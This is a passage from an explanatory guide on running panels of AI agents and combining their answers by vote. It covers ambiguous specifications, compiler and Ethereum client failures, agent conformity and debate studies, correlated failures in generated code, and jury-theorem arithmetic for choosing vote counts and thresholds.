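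The programs also often agreed when the task description gave little reason for it. On those altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved alike in 50% to 73% of cases, so a check for disagreement would have passed at least half of the faulty descriptions. Each comparison used programs from a single model, and a panel of different models might have disagreed on some of these tasks.

Clarifying questions helped only modestly in a simulation. GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs for each ambiguous MBPP task and asked a question whenever they differed. A second model that knew the intended program answered. The success rate rose from 36% to 51%, still far below the 76% that GPT-4.1-mini achieved with the original wording. By the end, the programs agreed on every task, but on 49% of tasks they agreed on something wrong, up from 23% before the first question. The model based its questions on differences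 between the programs, so if two wrong programs differed only in how they treated an empty list, it asked about empty lists.

More programs catch some of the rarer readings. If a share *s* of the programs that a model would write follow a second reading, the chance that *k* independent samples all miss it is

(1 − *s*)ᵏ

If one program in five would return 3 March, the chance of missing that reading is 33% with five programs, 11% with ten and 1% with twenty. For a reading that turns up in only 1% of programs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 programs. For the 378 MBPP tasks, Richter and Papadakis put the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at $13 for ten programs per task and more than $391 for 300. If *s* is zero, as with the month-end rule, no number of programs will reveal the reading.

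The simplest way for the customer to find these gaps without relying on disagreement is to write down a few inputs with the outputs they want, choosing awkward cases such as 31 January, 30 April and 29 February. The agents may ignore an example, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the repeating connections, but the customer can run each program on it and see the failure.

Another method is to trace behaviour back to the text. In *BeSpec* (2026), a language model predicts what the finished program should do and links each prediction to the clause that supports it. When a prediction turns out to be wrong or doubtful, the link shows which clause may need repair. For the date function, the model might predict that 30 April gives 30 May and cite "one month later", the only relevant clause. A customer who sees the two side by side may notice that the clause leaves the date ambiguous.

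### When a written standard overrides the vote

A vote works much better when the specification determines the answer to every question the voters face. Testing C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions, is a good example. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the team built to write random C programs. The team ran each program through several compilers, compared the results and treated any compiler in the minority as probably wrong. *Finding Compiler Bugs with Random Testing*, the team's poster about an earlier tool, gives a simple case. A program stores 1 in a variable, replaces it with 0 and then copies the variable onto itself. The C standard requires the result to be 0, but GCC, a widely used compiler, produced 1.

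The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. Compilers may then do anything, so whether their outputs agree doesn't show which is correct. Csmith avoids generating programs with undefined behaviour, so each program has one correct output. The date function still has this problem, because its specification doesn't define the result for 31 January.

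In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Yet the team never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result, let alone a majority, probably because most of the bugs were deep inside the optimisers, which are built differently in each compiler, and had little to do with how developers interpreted the standard. The team accepted that the vote would miss an error that all the compilers shared.

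Occasionally a standard changes to match the majority of its implementations. The 1999 version of C seemed to define the remainder when the smallest integer is divided by −1, but most compilers treated it as undefined. The next version explicitly made it undefined.

A majority did share an error on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Validators put down a deposit and vote on which blocks of transactions to accept. On 24 February 2025 developers activated an upgrade that required each client, the software validators run, to read new deposits from a particular address, which differs from one network to another. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) reports that three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for Holesky. Some used the main network's address, while others had no setting and fell back on a string of zeros, so all three looked for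 deposits in the wrong place.

All three clients accepted an invalid block. According to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, they ran on so much of the network that a super-majority voted for it. Sigma Prime's program, Lighthouse, follows the chain with the most votes, so it stayed on the invalid chain until its developers added an option to ignore the bad block. The network went two weeks without finality, the state in which votes make older blocks permanent. It recovered only when operators had moved enough validators to the valid minority chain.

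The standard for the new deposits is *EIP-6110* (2022), by Kalinin, Ryan and Davies. It requires a block to list every deposit made through the deposit contract, so a block that broke this rule was invalid however many validators had voted for it. But the standard's table of settings lists only the contract's address on the main network, and Besu's developers traced their error to this gap. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that Besu defaulted to the main network's address when it had no other. The developers recommended that standards include the test networks' settings, and that clients stop with an error when a value is missing instead of using a default.

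The same advice suits a panel of agents. The customer can tell each agent to list any rule it had to supply itself, and to give an input whose output depends on that rule. Models often flag clear text as ambiguous, so without the example inputs the lists may be long and mostly useless. Under this instruction, an agent that returns 28 February for 31 January should also report that it chose the rule for missing days, even if every other agent chose the same one.

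## Keep the agents independent

Agents' votes count as separate opinions only if the agents don't influence one another and don't share the same weaknesses. Keeping the agents apart prevents influence, but they can still share weaknesses.

### How several votes become one

Suppose three agents each choose between two refunds and are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and all three are wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right 93% of the time. If the second and third agents instead copy the first one's answer, every vote is unanimous, but the answer is right only 70% of the time, because the company has counted one agent's judgement three times.

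Real agents don't always copy. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured how strongly they follow a majority. (The journal *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026.) The researchers gave each agent in a group one of two arbitrary opinions at random. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it everyone else's opinion and asked it to choose again. Nobody told the agents to agree, and neither opinion was better than the other. For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first opinion roughly followed this formula:

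P(*m*) = ½ [tanh(β*m*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, β is the majority force, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If 60% of the group holds the first opinion, *m* is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the lead doesn't grow. With β = 3.75, an agent chooses it 82% of the time, and the lead grows until almost everyone agrees. GPT-4 Turbo's groups closely followed a theoretical curve with β = 3.75.

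In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, the tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew. Groups of Llama 3 70B agents stopped agreeing reliably above about 30 members, GPT-4o above about 80 and GPT-4 Turbo above about 1,000. So up to about 1,000 agents can agree unanimously on a question with no right answer, and the option they settle on is a matter of chance.

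Interaction can even lead a group to an answer its members would not have chosen alone. Quadir, writing for City St George's, University of London, describes a 2026 study in which random pairs of agents earned a reward for choosing the same word. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

Agents also follow a majority on questions that have a right answer. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked models simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third in length. Models that were nearly perfect alone often gave the wrong answer after reading that other participants had given it. They conformed more as the pictures got harder, so agents are least independent on the questions where the company most needs separate opinions. In tests with one model, Qwen2.5 32B, conformity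 fell sharply when as few as a fifth of the answers shown were right.

Agents can lose their independence without talking to each other. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six models answer a question, read six unattributed lines asserting a wrong answer, and answer again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when only asked to double-check. Presenting the wrong answer as part of a corrupted log had about the same effect (67.7%), and presenting it as a retrieved reference had a larger one (80.4%). These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may resist better. Still, isolation should cover files, logs, shared memory and web pages as well as messages, because a billing agent that finds another agent's program in a shared folder is no longer independent.

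Influence between agents matters more because wrong answers seem to spread more easily than right ones. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of mistakes that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%. The questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of the gap. The models also differed greatly, with Qwen2.5-7B abandoning 95.5% of its right answers when the peers were unanimously wrong and Gemma 2 9B abandoning 18.4%.

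### Debate compared with a simple vote

Many systems let agents influence each other on purpose. In a debate, each agent answers, reads the others' answers and answers again, and a majority vote usually settles the result after the last round. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this with a vote on the first answers. They used five copies of one model and nine forms of debate, which differed in length and in who could read whose answers. These are the average scores over seven benchmarks:

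| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

With Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the form of debate that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%, which is practically a tie. Voting is still preferable in a tie because it needs only one round of answers.

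Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why debate adds so little. Imagine that an agent has ten tallies, six of them for the right answer, and so answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads an answer from an identical agent and adds a tally for it. With probability 0.6 its share of right tallies rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 6/11. The average is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 6.6/11 = 0.6

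Individual agents get better or worse, but the expected share of correct answers stays at 60% however many rounds they debate. A process with this property is called a martingale. The result assumes that the agents are equally good and give a wrong answer as much weight as a right one.

Debate also uses more model calls than voting, so a fair test gives both the same number. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared three rounds of debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, using 23 small models, and debate no longer had an advantage.

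The bigger problem for anyone who relies on agreement is that debate removes the warning a split vote gives. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model that debated for three rounds with copies that reconsidered their own answers for three rounds without seeing anyone else's. Debate was about 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two models, and an inconclusive 0.5 points more accurate for a third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after separate reconsideration.

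After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that had first disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose agents reconsidered separately. By then, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, while three separate agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10. In the three-round runs, when a two-to-one split became unanimous, the group settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

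The arguments in a debate transcript are weak evidence too. Batra and colleagues took agents that were about to change their answers and made them answer immediately, before writing any reasoning. In 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the model, the agents already gave the answer they later argued for. Among agents that changed their answers without reading other agents' answers, the figure was 13% to 35%.

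Deliberation moved agents away from typical human judgements in an experiment on moral dilemmas. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models 1,000 dilemmas about a self-driving car that has to harm one of two groups. The models voted privately and then, unless they already agreed, debated for up to five rounds. The researchers compared how much each attribute, such as age or species, affected the models' choices with earlier data from millions of people. The average distance from the human results rose from 0.209 for the private votes to 0.315 for the group decisions. The models were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before debate and 94.7% after. An agent that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote.

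Some of the increase in distance may come from the counting method. The first figure pools all 5,000 private votes, while the second uses one decision per dilemma. If four agents always save humans over animals and one always does the opposite, 80% of the pooled votes favor humans but all of the group's decisions do, even without debate. When the distance was measured for each of the five models separately, the average rose only from 0.28 to 0.31, and the distance fell slightly for two models. The experiment shows that debate made the models more alike and less typical of people. It does not show that debate made their decisions worse, because the dilemmas have no ground truth and the people in the earlier data had not deliberated.

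### When discussion helps

Defenders of debate can reply that these experiments mostly give agents little to tell each other. Copies of one model given the same question have the same information, and Qu and colleagues' simulated peers gave answers without reasons. Discussion is more useful when one agent knows something the others don't. If only one of five billing agents has the contract that sets the refund rule, the other four will outvote it unless it can show them the contract.

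*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing model of debate, in which discussion can beat the first majority vote under certain conditions. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* provides some evidence for this. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, while teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange.

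Discussion also helps when agents can tell which claims are right. Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. With five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 71% to 83%, well above the 77% for a plain vote. Running this version requires knowing the right answer, so nobody could use it in practice. Using the majority's answer in place of the right one improved on ordinary debate, but the average still fell slightly short of the plain vote.

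A claim that agents can check can partly substitute for a known answer. Agents can look up the sentence behind "The specification says that the company refunds the day of cancellation," and they can rerun a program that fails on a particular input, but they can't check anything in "I also got $21." The company should record the votes before any discussion starts and use the discussion only to collect checkable claims. If one of these claims reveals a clause that most agents missed, the company can clarify the clause and run new agents that haven't seen any other agent's answers.

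### What makes isolated agents fail differently

To reduce shared weaknesses, the company can change the temperature, the prompt, the programming language, the model or the model's developer. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At zero, five runs of a model give nearly the same answer, so a vote among them is pointless. But raising it mostly makes less likely answers more common. If a model gives a wrong one-word answer 90% of the time at temperature 1 and the right answer otherwise, it will still give the wrong answer 81% of the time at temperature 1.5.

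Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how model, language and prompt affect whether programs fail independently. They used 224 programming-contest problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for earlier models. Twelve models wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, using three prompts: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination produced five programs, for a total of 900 per problem. They kept the temperature at 0.6, so their results don't show the effect of changing it. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

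They then checked whether pairs of programs failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. If one program fails *F*ᵢ of *T* tests and another fails *F*ⱼ, the expected number of shared failures is

E = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ / *T*

The overlap score compares this with the number of shared failures actually observed, O:

Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = *F*ᵢ*F*ⱼ(*T* − *F*ᵢ)(*T* − *F*ⱼ) / *T*²(*T* − 1)

A score of 0 is what independence predicts. Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. By chance they should share 0.9 failures, and V is 0.49. The score then depends on how many failures they share:

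| Shared failures | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.0 |

The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. Both are far from the score expected if failures were independent. The higher score doesn't by itself show that failures overlapped more on edge cases, because the highest possible score grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty edge cases. Two programs with identical failures score √(*T* − 1) on *T* tests, which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for twenty. The formula also treats all tests as equally hard, so a test that most programs fail raises the score. Such a test can still make a majority vote wrong.

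Even programs that fail on different inputs can share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs and found one problem where 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these failures came from the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of a grid, where the task depended on how the values were arranged.

The overlap leaves a vote with little to gain. The average reliability, meaning the chance of passing all of a problem's tests, was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. (By a plain count, only 68% of the retained programs passed every test, so the 0.88 probably depends on how the paper averages over problems.) Five programs achieved 0.44 of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, which implies that independence would have raised reliability to about 0.95. The table shows how this share depends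 on what the five programs have in common:

| | Share of possible gain, all the same | Share of possible gain, mixed | Reliability, all the same | Reliability, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Prompt | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Mixing models helps most. Mixing programming languages helps somewhat, perhaps because programs in different languages use different libraries. For example, the date functions in Java and JavaScript treat 31 January differently. Mixing prompts makes hardly any difference, though Choi and colleagues found that its effect varied by subject. When they gave five copies of a model different roles, such as doctor or programmer, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 94.0% to 93.7% on school mathematics but rose from 79.4% to 82.4% on professional medicine.

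Results from Nogueira and colleagues suggest that choosing models from different developers isn't enough to keep agents independent, though the study did not test the developer separately from the model. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 come from different companies, yet they had an overlap score of 2.40, above the average. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 0.80, and votes among five of their programs achieved 69% of the possible gain. Stronger models generally shared fewer failures with other models, though each still tended to repeat its own. The study left out the largest models available at the time, so current models may overlap less.

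### Why weaker agents can make the vote worse

In the table, five programs from the same model are more reliable than a mixed group (0.94 against 0.91), although they gain less from voting. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the higher reliability to the basic tests, which discarded more programs from weak models. If 60 programs from a strong model and 20 from a weak one survive, the strong model's programs can form 5,461,512 different groups of five, and the weak model's only 15,504. The average for same-model groups therefore mostly reflects the strong models and doesn't show that using one model makes a vote better.

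It does show how much the quality of the agents matters. Suppose the company has one agent that is right 95% of the time and adds two different agents that are each right 70% of the time. Even if all their errors are independent, at least two of the three are right in only

0.7² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.889

of cases. The company has paid for two more agents and lowered its accuracy from 95% to 89%, because the weaker two can outvote the best one. With independent errors, each added agent would have to be right at least 81% of the time before the vote beat the best agent alone. With correlated errors the threshold is usually higher.

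The best pairing of models in the study, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. When two of the weaker models, Ministral 3 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, supplied the five programs, voting did worse than the average single program.

### Where to spend effort first

The company should isolate the agents first, because isolation takes little work and a varied panel loses its value once the agents copy each other. Each agent needs its own session and its own copy of the project, without access to the others' programs, notes or test results.

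Next, the company should run the agents on different models. It can test several models on questions with known answers, start with the most accurate and add others that are nearly as accurate, preferably from different developers. If no other model is nearly as accurate, the company may do better to use the best one alone.

The next option is to have the models write in different programming languages, provided they write them equally well. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, 45% of the Java programs passed every test but only 35% of the C programs did, so adding C could lower accuracy more than the added variety helps. Varying prompts and temperature is easy but comes last, because one model given five differently worded requests will mostly repeat its mistakes.

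## Choose the number of votes and the counting rule

The company has to decide which answers count as the same before it decides how many votes to collect or how large a lead to require. Suppose five agents, working separately, answer the refund question with "$21", "$21.00", "21 USD", "$22" and "$22". If the company compares the text, $22 wins with two votes against one for each of the others. If it compares the amounts, $21 wins three to two.

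### Decide which answers count as the same

Exact matching works when answers have a fixed format. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. Each move is written as three numbers (the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to), so agents that choose the same move write the same thing. The company can do nearly as well by asking for only a number, in dollars, and rounding it to the cent.

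Longer answers need to be matched by meaning. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then groups answers with similar lists. It puts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" together. But such a system might also group "The day of cancellation counts as used" with "The day of cancellation does not count as used", because their wording is nearly the same. The company would then believe the agents were unanimous when they had split. The system uses a language model to pick the best answer from the largest group, so in this case that one model would decide the question by itself.

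For programs, the company compares outputs on test inputs, and it can count the votes in two ways. Suppose programs A and B share a bug, C and D each have a bug of their own, and E is correct:

| Program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | right |
| C | right | wrong | right |
| D | right | right | wrong |
| E | right | right | right |

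If the company groups programs that match on all three inputs, A and B form the largest group, so the company picks a program with a bug. If it votes on each input separately, the right output wins three to two on the first input and four to one on the others. But this method requires the company to keep all five programs running.

### Why a majority can be right more often than its members

The French mathematician Condorcet published the original jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers. If every voter has the same chance *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. For an odd number of voters *n*, that chance is

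P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With three agents that are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%. These are the results for other panels:

| Accuracy of one agent | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 25 votes |
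|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.267 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| 0.7 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each vote has a 70% chance of being right, the share of right votes settles near 70% as the number of votes grows, so the majority is right.

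Adding two votes to a panel of three changes the result only if the first three split two to one and both new votes go against the leader. If each vote is 70% accurate, the new votes correct a wrong result in 9.3% of cases and overturn a right one in 4.0%. This raises the majority's accuracy by 5.3 points, from 78.4% to 83.7%. If *p* is the accuracy of a single vote, corrections and new errors always occur in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*, here seven to three. When *p* is below one half, the new errors outnumber the corrections, so each added pair of votes makes the majority less accurate.

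An even number of votes is wasteful on a two-answer question. If the company breaks ties by tossing a coin, four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

### More than two possible answers

Refund questions have many possible answers, and an agent may be right less than half the time. List and Goodin (2001) proved in *Epistemic Democracy* that the right answer is still the most likely plurality winner if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong answer, and errors are independent. Its chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

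How fast it does so depends mostly on the lead over the most popular wrong answer. These are some of their figures for the chance that the right answer wins outright:

| Chance of the right answer | Chances of the wrong answers | 11 votes | 51 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35%, 25% | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 |
| 40% | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 |
| 35% | 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 0.506 | 0.883 | 0.974 |

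The voters in the last row are right least often, but they make the best large panel because their errors are spread over more wrong answers. In the first row, 11 votes do barely better than one, partly because a tie counts as a failure. A large panel also needs a plurality rule when the right answer gets only about 40% of the votes, because a rule that requires more than half will almost never return an answer.

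### When more votes lower the accuracy

The agents must be more likely to choose the right answer than a wrong one on each question, and a good average does not guarantee this. Suppose the company has two kinds of two-answer questions. An agent is right with probability 0.9 on 80% of them and with probability 0.3 on the other 20%, perhaps because the specification has a misleading example.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
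|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.821 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.819 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.017 | 0.803 |

As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%, the share of easy questions. Using only the agents' average accuracy of 78% in Condorcet's formula gives an accuracy of 97% for a majority of nine votes, but the actual figure is 82%.

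Accuracy falls after five votes because a single agent gets 30% of the hard questions right more or less by luck, and adding votes makes those lucky answers less likely to win. By then, accuracy on the easy questions can improve too little to offset the loss. If a single agent got only 10% of the hard questions right, there would be few correct answers to lose. Overall accuracy would be 0.74 with one vote and 0.795 with five, and it would keep rising toward 0.80 with more votes.

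The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a theorem that covers the second case. Adding voters never lowers the majority's accuracy if, for every x above 0, questions on which voters' accuracy is 0.5 + x are at least as common as questions on which it is 0.5 − x. The first example doesn't meet this condition, because it has questions at 0.3 and none at 0.7.

Language models have shown the same rise and fall. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 judge 500 factual claims by choosing one of four verdicts, such as "supported" or "not enough evidence". As they increased the number of votes per claim from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. On one claim the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was bound to get it wrong. A current model would probably find fewer of these claims hard,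 but the effect requires only that a wrong answer be the most likely one on some questions.

For a mixture of two kinds of two-answer question, Chen and colleagues also derived the best number of votes. If a share α of the questions is easy, with accuracy *p*₁, and the rest have accuracy *p*₂, it is about

2 ln[α(2*p*₁ − 1) / (1 − α)(1 − 2*p*₂)] / ln[*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]

In the example this is 2 ln 8 / ln 2.33, or 4.9, which agrees with the table. To use the formula, the company has to know how its questions divide, which requires some questions with known answers.

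### How much confidence a lead justifies

The votes alone do not show which kind of question the company is facing. An article by Goodin in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* gives the example of a large electorate that splits 60 to 40. The average voter's accuracy must then be either 0.6 or 0.4, and telling which requires evidence other than the vote.

If the company does know the agents' accuracy on a two-answer question, and had no reason to favour either answer beforehand, a lead of *d* votes makes the leading answer right with probability

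1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ)

For agents that are right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Lead | Example among five votes | Chance the leader is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3–2 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 4–1 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 5–0 | 0.986 |

After a 3–2 vote, the company knows no more than if it had asked one agent. Only the margin matters, not the total number of votes or the majority's share of them. An 8–6 split and a 2–0 split both give a 0.845 probability that the majority is right.

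This suggests collecting votes until one answer is far enough ahead, instead of fixing the number in advance. Meyerson and colleagues did that. If each agent is right 70% of the time and the required lead is three votes, the leading answer is right 92.7% of the time after an average of 6.4 votes. A fixed panel of eleven reaches only 92.2%. The average is lower because the first few agents agree on many questions, so voting stops early.

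Their system solved a version of Towers of Hanoi that takes more than a million moves, with no errors, by holding a separate vote on each move. On a task that long, a small change in the required lead makes a large difference. If an agent is right on 99% of moves and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong, a lead of three votes gives it about a 34% chance of finishing all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle correctly, and a lead of four gives it a 99% chance. The team also discarded badly formatted responses, on the theory that an agent that gets the format wrong has often got the reasoning wrong too. The method works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one on any move. A refund task with even one misleading step would fail at that step almost every time.

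### Expect some disagreement

A company that sees its agents split may conclude that something has gone wrong with them. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how often independent, competent agents would split anyway. They count a split, which they call visible dissent, when each side of a two-answer question has at least two votes. For *K* agents with accuracy *p* and error rate *q* = 1 − *p*, its probability is

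1 − *q*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*ᴷ⁻¹(*Kq* + *p*)

Five agents that are each right 70% of the time split 3–2 on 44% of questions. With twenty agents that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right on more than 99.999% of questions, but at least two agents dissent on about 61%.

As the panel grows, both a right majority and a visible split become nearly certain. A split approaches certainty faster than a right majority when the agents' accuracy is below 0.8. Each added vote multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*) and the chance of a nearly unanimous panel by roughly *p*, where *p* is the agents' accuracy and *q* = 1 − *p*. These factors are equal when *p* = 4*q*, which is an accuracy of 0.8. Splits never become as common as right majorities at an accuracy of 0.8 or above, but below that they eventually become at least as common, starting at 6 agents for an accuracy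 of 0.6, 14 for 0.7 and 32 for 0.75.

The 4/5 is how often each agent is right, not the share of votes an answer should have to reach. Sasahara and colleagues do not offer the crossing as a signal to stop adding agents, since a larger panel still gives a more accurate majority. It is more useful as a warning to whoever designs the display that people who see only "8 agents say yes, 6 say no" may distrust a majority that deserves some trust. They still should not ignore the split, because with fourteen agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% after an 8–6 vote.

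Too little disagreement can be a bad sign. If five agents known to be right 70% of the time split 3–2 on only 20% of questions, they may be sharing errors, or the questions may vary widely in difficulty. The company would have to measure how much the agents' errors overlap to find out.

### Set the threshold by what each mistake costs

A threshold trades two mistakes against each other: accepting a wrong answer, and rejecting a right one that someone then has to find by hand. Take the agents from the earlier refund example, which give the right amount, $21, 40% of the time and each of six wrong amounts 10% of the time. With five independent votes, the common rules do this:

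| Rule | Accepts $21 | Accepts a wrong amount | Accepts nothing | Accepted answers that are right | The same, if every error is $22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, ties broken at random | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 32% |
| Simple majority (three votes) | 32% | 5% | 63% | 86% | 32% |
| Supermajority (four votes) | 9% | 0.3% | 91% | 97% | 21% |
| Unanimity | 1% | 0.006% | 99% | 99% | 12% |

Plurality suits decisions where a mistake does little harm, such as choosing which draft reply a clerk will read first. Unanimity suits payments that the company cannot get back, but it lets any agent block a payment, so one broken agent can block them all.

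The last column shows that when the agents share a wrong answer that is more likely than the right one, a stricter threshold makes the accepted answers worse, because the wrong answer reaches four or five votes more easily than the right one.

Rough cost estimates are enough to choose between the middle rows. Suppose checking a refund by hand costs $2 and always gives the right amount, while paying a wrong refund costs $20 in complaints and corrections. The company should accept an answer only if it has less than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the scattered-error case, an answer with exactly three votes is wrong 17% of the time, so it should go to a person. An answer with exactly four is wrong 3% of the time, so the company can pay it.

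For a yes-or-no question, the two answers can have different thresholds. Suppose five independent agents look for fraudulent payments, and each flags 80% of the frauds and 5% of the honest payments:

| Block the payment if | Frauds blocked | Honest payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any agent flags it | 99.97% | 23% |
| at least three flag it | 94% | 0.12% |
| all five flag it | 33% | 0.00003% |

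A bank might choose the first rule if it can release a blocked payment after a phone call, but would not if it closes the customer's account. Sasahara and colleagues would make a similar exception by keeping minority answers visible when they point to a serious risk.

### Let the panel or its members abstain

Every rule above except plurality lets the panel return no answer. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with language models. Requiring a very large share of the votes made the remaining answers much more trustworthy, while the number of questions answered fell relatively modestly. The paper recommends this approach for work such as medicine and data labelling, where not every question needs an automatic answer.

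The size of the loss depends on the agents. The refund agents above almost never reach four votes out of five, but agents that are right 90% of the time put at least four votes on the right answer in 92% of cases.

Individual agents can abstain too, if their instructions allow it. In the study of Nepali comments, that option removed some of the models' false agreement. For the refund question, the company can let agents answer "the specification does not say". It should also decide beforehand how to count abstentions. If three agents answer $21 and two abstain, $21 has all the votes cast but the support of only three fifths of the panel. Measuring support against the whole panel is safer, since two agents have reported that they cannot tell.

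Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proved a jury theorem for agents that use their own track record to decide whether to vote. Each agent first answers practice questions and learns whether it was right. It uses its tally to calculate the probability that its accuracy is above one half, and it votes on the real question only if that probability exceeds a threshold. After three right answers and two wrong ones, an agent with no earlier record would put the probability at about 65%, so it would vote if the threshold were 50% and abstain if it were 75%. The majority's chance of being right still approaches 1 as agents join, provided that their average accuracy stays a fixed amount above one half and that competent agents always have some minimum chance of voting.

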